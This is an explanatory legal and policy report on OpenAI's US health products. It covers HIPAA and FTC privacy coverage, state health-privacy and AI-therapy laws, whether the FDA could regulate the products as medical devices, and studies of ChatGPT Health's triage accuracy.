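# Regulation, Privacy and Liability of OpenAI's Medical-Advice Products

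## OpenAI's health products and the privacy law that covers each

OpenAI offers three products in the United States for medical questions: one for the public, one for hospitals and other care organisations, and one for individual clinicians. A patient and a nurse can ask about the same blood result and get much the same explanation, but federal privacy law treats the two conversations very differently. This is because the main statute, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies to certain organisations rather than to all health data.

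### The products and who uses them

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, its consumer product, on 7 January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* and gave access to a small group of early users from a waitlist. Users connect medical records, Apple Health or a wellness app, and ChatGPT uses that data to explain test results, prepare questions for an appointment or follow trends in sleep and exercise. On 23 July 2026, in *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI opened the feature, renamed "Health in ChatGPT", to US users aged 18 and over on free and paid plans. By early November, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* help page described a setting that lets parents turn the feature off for a linked teenager's account, so the feature is probably no longer limited to adults.

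Far more people ask ChatGPT about their health than have connected a record to it. In January, OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people ask it healthcare questions every day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users does so in a given week. In July, OpenAI put the weekly number above 300 million. These figures are worldwide and cover all of ChatGPT. OpenAI's special promises about connected data do not apply to someone who types symptoms into an ordinary chat with nothing connected.

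OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for organisations, on 8 January 2026, with Cedars-Sinai, Boston Children's Hospital and HCA Healthcare among the first customers (*Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare*). Staff use it to search medical evidence with citations, apply the hospital's care protocols, and draft discharge summaries or requests for insurers' approval. In November OpenAI added agents that operate other healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

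The third product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, launched on 22 April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*. It is free for individual US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists who pass a licence check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page tells them not to enter identifiable patient data until they sign a privacy contract with the company.

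These products also raise legal questions beyond privacy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device, based largely on the purpose for which its maker offers it. State licensing boards decide who may diagnose and treat patients, and act against those who do so without a licence. Civil courts decide whether a person harmed by a bad answer can recover money, and from whom.

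### How HIPAA applies to one blood result

HIPAA applies to a copy of health data only if whoever holds that copy is a covered entity or a business associate. Covered entities are health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and care providers that send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically. A clinic that takes only cash may not qualify. A business associate is a contractor that handles patient data on a covered entity's behalf. HIPAA requires the two to have a written contract, called a Business Associate Agreement, but under the federal rules a contractor that does this work is a business associate even if no one has signed one.

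Medical records can lose HIPAA protection when a patient sends them to an app. Patients have a federal right to a copy of their records and can send that copy to an app of their choosing. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, has advised hospitals that they are not responsible for what the app later does with the data, unless the app works for the hospital. *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*, a blog post from Paubox, a company that sells secure email to care providers, describes HIPAA protection as "jurisdictional, not technical", so encryption inside an app cannot restore it.

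As a covered entity, a hospital that runs a cholesterol test may use the result for treatment, billing and running the hospital, but it needs the patient's written authorisation to sell the result or use it for most kinds of marketing. If the result leaks, the hospital must notify the patient.

When the patient connects the hospital's portal to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI receives a second copy of the records on behalf of the patient, not the hospital. OpenAI offers no Business Associate Agreement for the feature and tells covered entities not to use it. HIPAA therefore does not govern OpenAI's copy. Sara Geoghegan, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, told The Record (*ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*) that connecting records "would remove" HIPAA's protection from them. This is true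 of OpenAI's copy, but HIPAA still protects the original in the hospital's files.

In the third case, a nurse at the same hospital types the result into ChatGPT for Healthcare. The hospital has signed the agreement, so OpenAI is its business associate. The November 2024 text of OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum limits the company's use of patient data to what the contract and the law allow. It also requires OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to keep that use to the minimum necessary, report improper disclosures to the hospital, and open its HIPAA records to federal inspectors. OpenAI also promises not to train models on what staff enter.

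The contract does not cover some functions that staff on a busy ward could use by mistake. *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists these exclusions, which include scheduled tasks that run when something happens in a connected app and an "improved memory" that draws on past chats. OpenAI switches both off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but an administrator can switch them on, and staff must then keep patient data away from them. The nurse cannot use a personal account instead. Registered nurses are not on the eligibility list for ChatGPT for Clinicians, and pasting a patient's result into consumer ChatGPT would ordinarily be an improper disclosure for which the hospital is responsible.

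HIPAA does not cover ChatGPT Health, but OpenAI's own contract shows that it does cover the company's hospital product. The news site Startup Fortune was therefore too broad when it wrote in July that HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and their business associates, and that "OpenAI is none of those things." EPIC excerpted the article as *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026).

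### The promises on consumer data, and how they changed

Where HIPAA doesn't apply, users' privacy depends largely on what OpenAI has told them. Geoghegan's main objection in January was that the company "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and can change its terms at any time. A good deal of evidence from the year since then supports her objection.

In January OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as a separate space. It said that health information and memories would "never flow back" into other chats, and that it would not train its foundation models (the large general models behind its products) on conversations there. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, told The Record that this separation had to be "airtight", particularly as OpenAI was moving into advertising.

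In July, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission, instead of only in the separate health space. It had found that over 70% of early users' health conversations took place in ordinary chats. At first, ChatGPT asked before each use unless the user chose otherwise. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", two steps looser than "Always ask". People who had used the early version kept their old chats in a project that preserved the earlier separation.

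In July, OpenAI still promised not to train on connected records, or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's general training setting. The promise was still on its help page in early November. On 19 November, OpenAI updated its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). The company still promises not to use the synced data itself to train foundation models or target advertising, but it may now use conversations that refer to the data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The relevant setting is on by default, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an account on the anonymous site The AI Downside that draws on OpenAI's documentation.

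The cholesterol result in the synced lab report is therefore not used for training, but a conversation in which ChatGPT repeats and explains it may be. A user who connected records in August, relying on the July wording, would have to learn of the change and visit a settings page to restore the earlier protection.

OpenAI's other promises are more stable. The company encrypts all chats in storage and in transit, with additional encryption for connected health information. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already quoted in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. OpenAI also says it does not sell personal data, though it reserves the right to disclose data in a business transaction. Critics quoted in The Record had in mind the bankruptcy of 23andMe, in which the genetic-testing company's customer data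 went up for sale.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can enforce

A company's privacy promises to consumers are legally enforceable even where HIPAA does not apply. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2023 it brought such a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had shared users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. The remedy for a first offence under Section 5 is often mild, because the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct and can seek fines only if the company breaks it.

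Section 5 also limits how a company may change its terms, which is relevant to Geoghegan's point. In cases against Gateway Learning in 2004 and the genetic-testing firm 1Health.io in 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had acted unfairly by applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one, without asking the people concerned. OpenAI can offer new terms for new conversations, but using conversations from August under terms written in November would be much harder to defend. OpenAI does not state in the notice which conversations the new rule covers, and a Section 5 case would probably depend on that.

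The FTC's second tool is the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers holders of personal health records outside HIPAA. The rule defines such a record as an electronic record of identifiable health information that can draw on multiple sources and is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual. ChatGPT Health very likely meets this definition, because it pulls lab results from hospital portals and activity data from a phone and shows them to the user in one tab. The rule's exception for business associates does not help OpenAI, since it applies only to the extent that a company is acting as one. Still, the rule's application to a general chatbot with a health tab is untested.

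If the rule does apply, OpenAI must notify users and the FTC when someone acquires their unsecured health data without their authorisation. The FTC reads the rule to cover a company's own unauthorised disclosures as well as hacking. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the drug-discount service GoodRx paid $1.5 million for sharing users' data with advertising companies. Training a model in-house fits that reading poorly, because no outsider acquires the data.

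### Washington and California

Some state laws go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, protects information that is linkable to a consumer and identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. It applies regardless of a company's revenue, but exempts data that HIPAA already protects. In its *Health Privacy Notice*, OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information ChatGPT Health users provide "may constitute" consumer health data under the Washington law and a similar one in Nevada.

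The Act allows a company to collect health data with consent, or as far as necessary to provide what the consumer asked for. The company must disclose any purpose missing from its published policy and get consent before using the data for that purpose. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, and accepting general terms of use does not count. A training setting that is on by default therefore looks like weak evidence of consent. OpenAI could argue that the November notice discloses the purpose and that better health answers are part of the service. This argument is untested, and it is stronger for people who connected their records after 19 November than for those who did so before. Washington's attorney general and consumers can both sue, but a consumer must show injury to business or property, which is difficult when the complaint is that a chat was used for training.

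Of these laws, California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act is the least certain to apply. It treats a business as a care provider, for the Act's purposes only, if the business offers consumers software designed to maintain medical information so that they can manage it. The records tab in ChatGPT Health seems to fit that description. A business covered by the Act needs a patient's authorisation to use medical information for anything unnecessary to the patient's care, and each patient can claim $1,000 for a negligent release without proving actual harm.

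It is unclear whether the California Act covers ChatGPT Health, partly because "medical information" must be in the possession of a care provider or similar body, or derived from one. The cholesterol result qualifies because it came from a hospital. Step counts from a phone and symptoms that the user types are more doubtful, unless OpenAI's own deemed status as a provider is enough to make them medical information. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant, not designed to maintain medical records. In the notice, OpenAI names the Washington and Nevada statutes but not California's.

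### Subpoenas and court orders

Startup Fortune also warned that litigants could subpoena health data from ChatGPT "with far fewer procedural hurdles" than data from a doctor. This is partly right. Under HIPAA, a hospital that receives a lawyer's subpoena without a judge's order may comply only after it gets assurance that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient or has sought a protective order. State law usually adds a privilege for what patients tell their doctors. Neither protection covers a conversation with a consumer chatbot. If the user is a party to a lawsuit, such as an injury claim or a custody dispute, the other side can demand the relevant chats from the user.

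Getting a user's conversations directly from OpenAI may be harder than Startup Fortune suggested. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from giving the contents to a private litigant on a subpoena alone, and generally requires police to get a warrant. But Congress wrote the law with email in mind, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot conversation counts as a stored communication. OpenAI reserves the right to disclose data when it believes in good faith that the law requires it. Crawford asked in January whether the company would tell users about police requests. The notice contains no answer to that question, which is pressing for anyone discussing an abortion.

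Court orders can override the deletion promise too. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that consumers had erased. The general requirement lasted until September. The court later made OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The suit was not about health, and these events predate ChatGPT Health, but the 30-day promise would not stop a judge from issuing similar orders.

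### What OpenAI wants from lawmakers

OpenAI set out its view of the gap in April 2026, in a policy blueprint called *Keeping Patients First*. It says that AI companies working inside the healthcare system should comply with HIPAA, and that companies outside it "should also apply strong protections", namely encryption, meaningful user control and transparency about whether and how they train on the data. OpenAI does not ask in the blueprint for HIPAA, or any other statute, to cover those outside companies.

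OpenAI says policymakers should apply the ban on "information blocking" (obstructing patients' access to their electronic records) to all providers, including laboratories and pharmacies that the current rule misses. It says they should also extend portability rights to data from wearables and home monitors, and to appointments and referrals. But OpenAI addresses companies, including itself, when it discusses protecting the data once it has moved.

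There is a good case for the first half. OpenAI argues that patients cannot put together records scattered across several providers, and that an AI system gives worse help when it has only a fraction of someone's history. But each new right to move data also increases the amount of data outside HIPAA, where it is covered by company promises like the ones OpenAI rewrote in November. The blueprint's standard would not have prevented that rewrite. OpenAI asked companies to be transparent about training, and users who read the November notice do learn that their conversations may be used for training.

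In November 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who then chaired the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would create federal privacy, security and breach-notification rules for health apps and wearables that HIPAA does not cover. In late July 2026 Startup Fortune wrote that OpenAI still faced "no such federal constraint" on selling a diagnosis to an advertiser, which is accurate about HIPAA but overlooks Section 5. In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders were for a study and did not allege that any company had broken the law, and they came four months before OpenAI invited users to connect their medical records.

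## Whether a ChatGPT health feature is a medical device

The FDA does not currently regulate ChatGPT Health as a medical device. It is less clear whether it could, because the agency judges software one function at a time and ChatGPT Health performs many functions in the same chat window. The FDA could probably regulate advice on whether to call an ambulance, but almost certainly not advice on sleep.

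The maker of a moderate-risk medical device must usually get FDA clearance before selling it, and device makers generally have continuing duties, such as reporting serious injuries. A company whose product falls outside the device rules has none of these obligations to the FDA.

### The legal test

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device includes an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition. The FDA determines intended use from the maker's claims and other evidence, including the product's design and how the company distributes it.

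The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from this definition. The general wellness exclusion covers software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as the function is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Another exclusion covers software that stores or displays laboratory results with general background information, unless the maker intends the software to interpret those results.

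The clinical decision support exemption has four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a lab report or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

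ChatGPT Health fails the third condition, which limits the exemption to software for health care professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on the exemption, states that functions making recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The FDA could not remove this limit by rewriting the guidance, because the limit is in the statute.

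OpenAI could claim the exemption for ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians. Their citations help with the fourth condition, but the FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the software was developed and validated, which is harder to give for a general model. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition in the FDA's view, because the professional has too little time to check the reasoning. Software that lists cholesterol drugs for a doctor to consider can qualify, but software that raises an alarm for sepsis is still a device.

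Finally, the FDA has published a list of lower-risk functions that it does not intend to regulate even if they are devices, a policy called enforcement discretion. The list includes software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of care facility. More generally, the FDA says it applies this discretion to software that helps patients manage their own conditions without suggesting specific treatments. The FDA can change this policy without an act of Congress.

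To avoid medical-device regulation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI can rely on its claim that the product has no medical purpose, on the wellness and laboratory-data exclusions, or on the FDA's discretion.

### What the FDA loosened in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the decision support changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington (2026) found no fundamental shift toward deregulation in them.

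The main change for decision support concerns software that gives a professional one recommendation instead of a list, which the 2022 guidance excluded from the exemption. The FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) called the changes to this condition perhaps the most significant in the new guidance, and "a bit confusing". The FDA issued a corrected version of the guidance on 29 January.

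The wellness revision mainly helps makers of watches and rings. A wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin can now count as a wellness product if it is low-risk, does not guide specific clinical action, and is not offered by its maker for diagnosis or treatment. Any readings that resemble clinical values must be validated. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the FDA did not specifically address AI products in the revision. ChatGPT Health gained little from either document.

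### Three requests

Suppose a user with a connected watch asks how their sleep relates to exercise, and ChatGPT compares the two and suggests an earlier bedtime after hard workouts. This is a general wellness use, which the statute excludes from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion would not apply if the user asked whether the same data showed sleep apnoea, because the user would be requesting a diagnosis.

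Next, the user asks for a summary of new blood results. Showing the cholesterol figure beside the laboratory's normal range, with a general explanation of cholesterol, fits the exclusion for laboratory data. Explaining what the figure means given the user's history is interpretation, which the exclusion does not cover. The FDA would probably still take no action if ChatGPT only explained the result and suggested questions for a doctor. Recommending that the user start a particular statin would be much harder to defend. The FDA treats a list of cholesterol drugs shown to a doctor as exempt, but that exemption does not cover lists shown to patients.

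Finally, the user reports chest pain and asks whether to call an ambulance. No exclusion covers this request. OpenAI could point to the symptom checklists and care-facility questionnaires on the FDA's discretion list, which ChatGPT does resemble here. But those are structured tools with a limited set of questions, whereas ChatGPT accepts anything a user types and can draw on their medical records. The FDA also chose the tools on that list because they pose a lower risk, and a wrong answer about chest pain can be fatal. This request is the strongest candidate for device regulation, if the FDA could show that OpenAI intended ChatGPT for such requests.

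### What OpenAI's disclaimer settles

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and law student Alex Peile argue in the center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that a disclaimer cannot settle whether a product is a medical device. They write that the FDA may consider any relevant source, including the company's knowledge of how customers use the product. In their view, if OpenAI knows that people will ask about a lingering cough and builds nothing to stop them, that use is part of the design.

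The argument that the disclaimer is not decisive is right, but the inference from missing guardrails is weaker. Under an FDA rule dating from 2021, a company does not give an authorised device a new intended use merely by knowing that health professionals use it that way. ChatGPT Health has no authorisation, so the rule does not protect it directly, but the rule suggests that the FDA would want more evidence than user numbers.

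OpenAI's January policy paper describes how Ayrin Santoso entered her mother's symptoms into ChatGPT after her mother suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke, and her mother went to hospital. In April, OpenAI wrote that patients can use AI to explore symptoms and treatment options, and to know when to contact a clinician before a concern becomes an emergency. Both passages come from policy papers and discuss AI or ChatGPT in general, so they are not advertisements for ChatGPT Health. But they present triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) as a benefit of the technology, which is in tension with the disclaimer.

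Martin and Peile also say that the FDA "should be obligated" to act, but current law makes that unlikely. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

There is also a good case for the FDA's restraint. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, and that over 580,000 messages a week come from places more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. These figures measure demand rather than benefit, but many of these users would otherwise search the web or wait until morning. A medical encyclopaedia can explain chest pain without FDA review, so if tailoring an answer to the user brings regulation, companies may give vaguer answers. A long review could also keep a useful product off the market. The strength of this case depends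 on how good the answers are.

### The Mount Sinai study and the retests

The best-known test of ChatGPT Health found serious errors. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. They ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

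ChatGPT Health advised care within 24 to 48 hours, instead of an immediate trip to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also advised seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 responses where home care was enough.

The 52% figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the case. The study therefore shows a serious weakness in cases where the danger depends on how an illness is developing, but not that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

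The researchers also found that a banner offering crisis help appeared inconsistently. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone and in none of the 16 based on symptoms and normal test results.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The test required a single choice from four letters and did not allow clarifying questions. The researchers replied that their cases were clearer than what real patients type, so ordinary use was unlikely to go better.

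A later study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to each side. The researchers could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, 17% of the models' responses to the original prompt under-triaged the patient. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models answer freely.

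Every free-text error was advice to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow, so that rise is less damaging to OpenAI's argument than it looks. In 60% of the free-text answers, the models also made escalation depend on something the patient should check or report. In a separate experiment on the researchers' own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The format clearly affected the results, but it did not consistently make the models look worse.

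*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested a later model, ChatGPT-5.5, which under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions. This may reflect progress, but the study used different questions and did not test ChatGPT Health.

### Harms that nobody has to report

If the asthma error happened to a real user, the FDA might never learn of it. A device maker that learns its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury must report this to the agency, normally within 30 days. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) confirms that this duty applies even to lower-risk devices that need no review before sale. OpenAI has no such duty for ChatGPT Health while the FDA treats it as outside the device rules, so harms may become known only through lawsuits, journalists or researchers.

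This is a strong argument for device status, and it does not depend on putting every chatbot through a clinical trial. Reporting would still miss many cases. A user who stays at home with a worsening asthma attack, for example, may never tell OpenAI what happened. Device status would also not help if the FDA exercised enforcement discretion over the feature, because the agency normally leaves the reporting rules unenforced too.

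### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA discussed some of these problems on 18 August 2026 in a paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. The agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee had already met on generative AI devices in November 2024 and November 2025. The 2025 meeting was about mental health products, and participants asked where to draw the line between wellness products and regulated devices.

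In the paper, the FDA sketches a way to rate risk on two axes. The first is how independently a function acts, ranging from giving information, to directing the user's action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer.

The sleep question belongs at the low end of both axes, and the paper probably does not cover it, because the paper applies only to devices. An explanation of blood results is mostly information, but the consequences of an error depend on the test, since a misread potassium level can be far more dangerous than a misread cholesterol level. The FDA itself places the decision to go to an emergency department with chest pain high on the grid, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

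The FDA looks at the substance of an answer as well as its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency thinks adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive. A conversation can also start by giving information and drift towards giving instructions. The FDA is considering needless escalation as a harm alongside missed emergencies, so both kinds of error in the Mount Sinai study would count as harms.

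The FDA models its approach to pre-launch testing on how doctors are examined. Because no exam can cover every possible patient, the agency would check broad competencies, such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and asking the right follow-up questions. It would test the finished product, not only the underlying model, and then seek confirmation under realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, that confirmation could range from running the product on past cases to a prospective clinical study.

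The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics favours this approach, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. The risk is that more mistakes would reach patients before anyone found them.

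Another proposal would affect OpenAI as a supplier. Other companies build health software on its models, often without knowing how OpenAI trained them. Under the proposal, a model developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on a model's training data, known failures and update plans, and device makers could cite the file in their applications. Submitting the file would not authorise the model for medical use.

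The FDA took comments on its discussion paper until 19 October. In interviews with MedTech Dive, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring, and Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health, which the paper does not provide for. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say in the paper which functions are devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

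### Authorised devices and OpenAI's requests

Whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device depends partly on what counts as one. After the August paper, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any. But UpDoc, a diabetes company, says its app is the first FDA-cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients.

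The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a prescription app that calculates insulin instructions from a plan set by the patient's clinician. The calculation follows fixed rules, and the summary does not mention a language model. According to the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc's language model handles only the conversation. UpDoc's clearance is therefore a poor precedent for ChatGPT Health, where the model produces the medical content.

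OpenAI has been asking the FDA for a regulatory route designed for broader products. In January it urged the agency to develop a "clear and workable" policy for consumer AI devices, objecting that the agency might otherwise demand evidence for every disease that could come up in a product's use. In April it asked for a way to review generalist medical software without "exhaustive condition-by-condition submissions" where a company can limit the risk. It proposed that the FDA rely on representative clinical scenarios, other suitable data and monitoring after launch. It also wanted the FDA to clarify which AI systems fall outside device regulation.

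These proposals would favour OpenAI, which sells one general model for many purposes and could spread the cost of a single broad review across all of them. But testing every condition separately is impractical for a product that accepts any question, and the FDA's competency approach starts from the same difficulty. Still, the Mount Sinai results show the danger of relying on representative scenarios, because a test built around stroke and anaphylaxis would have missed the failures on asthma. OpenAI did not propose in either paper that companies report harms from consumer chatbots that the FDA does not regulate as devices.

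## State laws on AI therapy and on posing as a licensed clinician

The FDA regulates medical products, but states decide who may treat patients. Since 2025, several states have used that power to restrict chatbots, mostly in mental health. Their laws plainly cover a chatbot sold as a therapist but are much less clear about ChatGPT, which many people use as therapy even though OpenAI does not sell it that way.

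### What the Illinois Act forbids

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (the Illinois Act) on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Its central rule is that no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company therefore cannot comply by having a psychologist merely review its chatbot's transcripts.

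The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes this definition so broad that, on its own, it could cover a meditation class. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction, and self-help or educational material that is open to the public and does not purport to offer therapy.

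Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for what the Act calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes and finding outside resources for a client. They remain fully responsible for its output. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits do not appear to apply to psychiatrists.

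If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, the client must first receive written notice that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and agree in writing. The client can withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, as is also the case under Washington's health privacy law.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, based on the harm and circumstances. The Act does not give clients a right to sue. It is unclear whether IDFPR has penalised anyone under the Act.

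### A therapist's notes, an advertised therapist and a question about stress

The Act expressly permits a therapist to draft session notes with ChatGPT. Its consent rule covers only recorded or transcribed sessions, so it does not apply if she types from memory. If she uploads a transcript, she needs the client's written consent, and she may not ask ChatGPT to judge from it how depressed the client sounded. HIPAA may also restrict her choice of product, since psychologists and social workers are not eligible for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

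A start-up that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models and advertises it in Illinois as a therapist breaks the Act's central rule. Disclosing that the therapist is an AI would not help, because the Act forbids the service itself as well as any deception about it. OpenAI's own exposure is smaller because it only supplies the model, while the start-up offers therapy to the public.

The hardest case is a user who asks ChatGPT how to cope with stress at work. OpenAI does not advertise ChatGPT as therapy, but the Illinois Act forbids providing therapy even if it is not advertised. Whether OpenAI may answer therefore depends on whether the conversation is a service "provided to" improve mental health, and the Act does not specify whose purpose counts. If the user's purpose is enough, OpenAI could break the law just by answering. If the company's purpose counts, OpenAI can argue that it provides a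 general assistant and that the user chose the subject.

The state would have some good arguments. The Act's purpose clause mentions "unregulated artificial intelligence systems", and OpenAI knows that people turn to ChatGPT when they are distressed. The self-help exemption fits a list of breathing exercises better than it fits several weeks of replies tailored to one person's panic attacks. The Act's definition of "therapeutic communication" includes emotional support and reassurance, which would describe many ChatGPT conversations, but it applies only in a clinical or professional setting, and the Act uses it to restrict licensed therapists.

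Answering a single question about stress is probably lawful. Courts tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, and if the Illinois law covered such an answer, any general chatbot would run a legal risk by discussing bad moods there. The risk is greater when someone returns every night and ChatGPT takes them through a structured course of treatment for depression, and it would be greater still if OpenAI built a feature for that purpose.

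The total penalty a company could face is also uncertain, because the Act does not define a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that an app advertised as a therapist has 500 users in Illinois and each has four conversations with it. If offering the app counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $10,000, which a well-funded company could treat as a cost of doing business. If each of the 2,000 conversations is a violation, the maximum is $20 million. IDFPR could impose far less in either case.

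### Nevada, Utah and California

Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, depends more on what the company does than on what the user wants. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits AI companies from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental health care, or that a system is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. A separate provision bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors and psychologists.

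ChatGPT is a general system, so an ordinary conversation about stress very likely falls outside Nevada's ban. But the law's phrase "specifically programmed" could discourage companies from making chatbots safer for people in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses to such people. A regulator could cite that work as evidence that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to provide care, even though OpenAI did it to make the conversations safer and direct people to human help.

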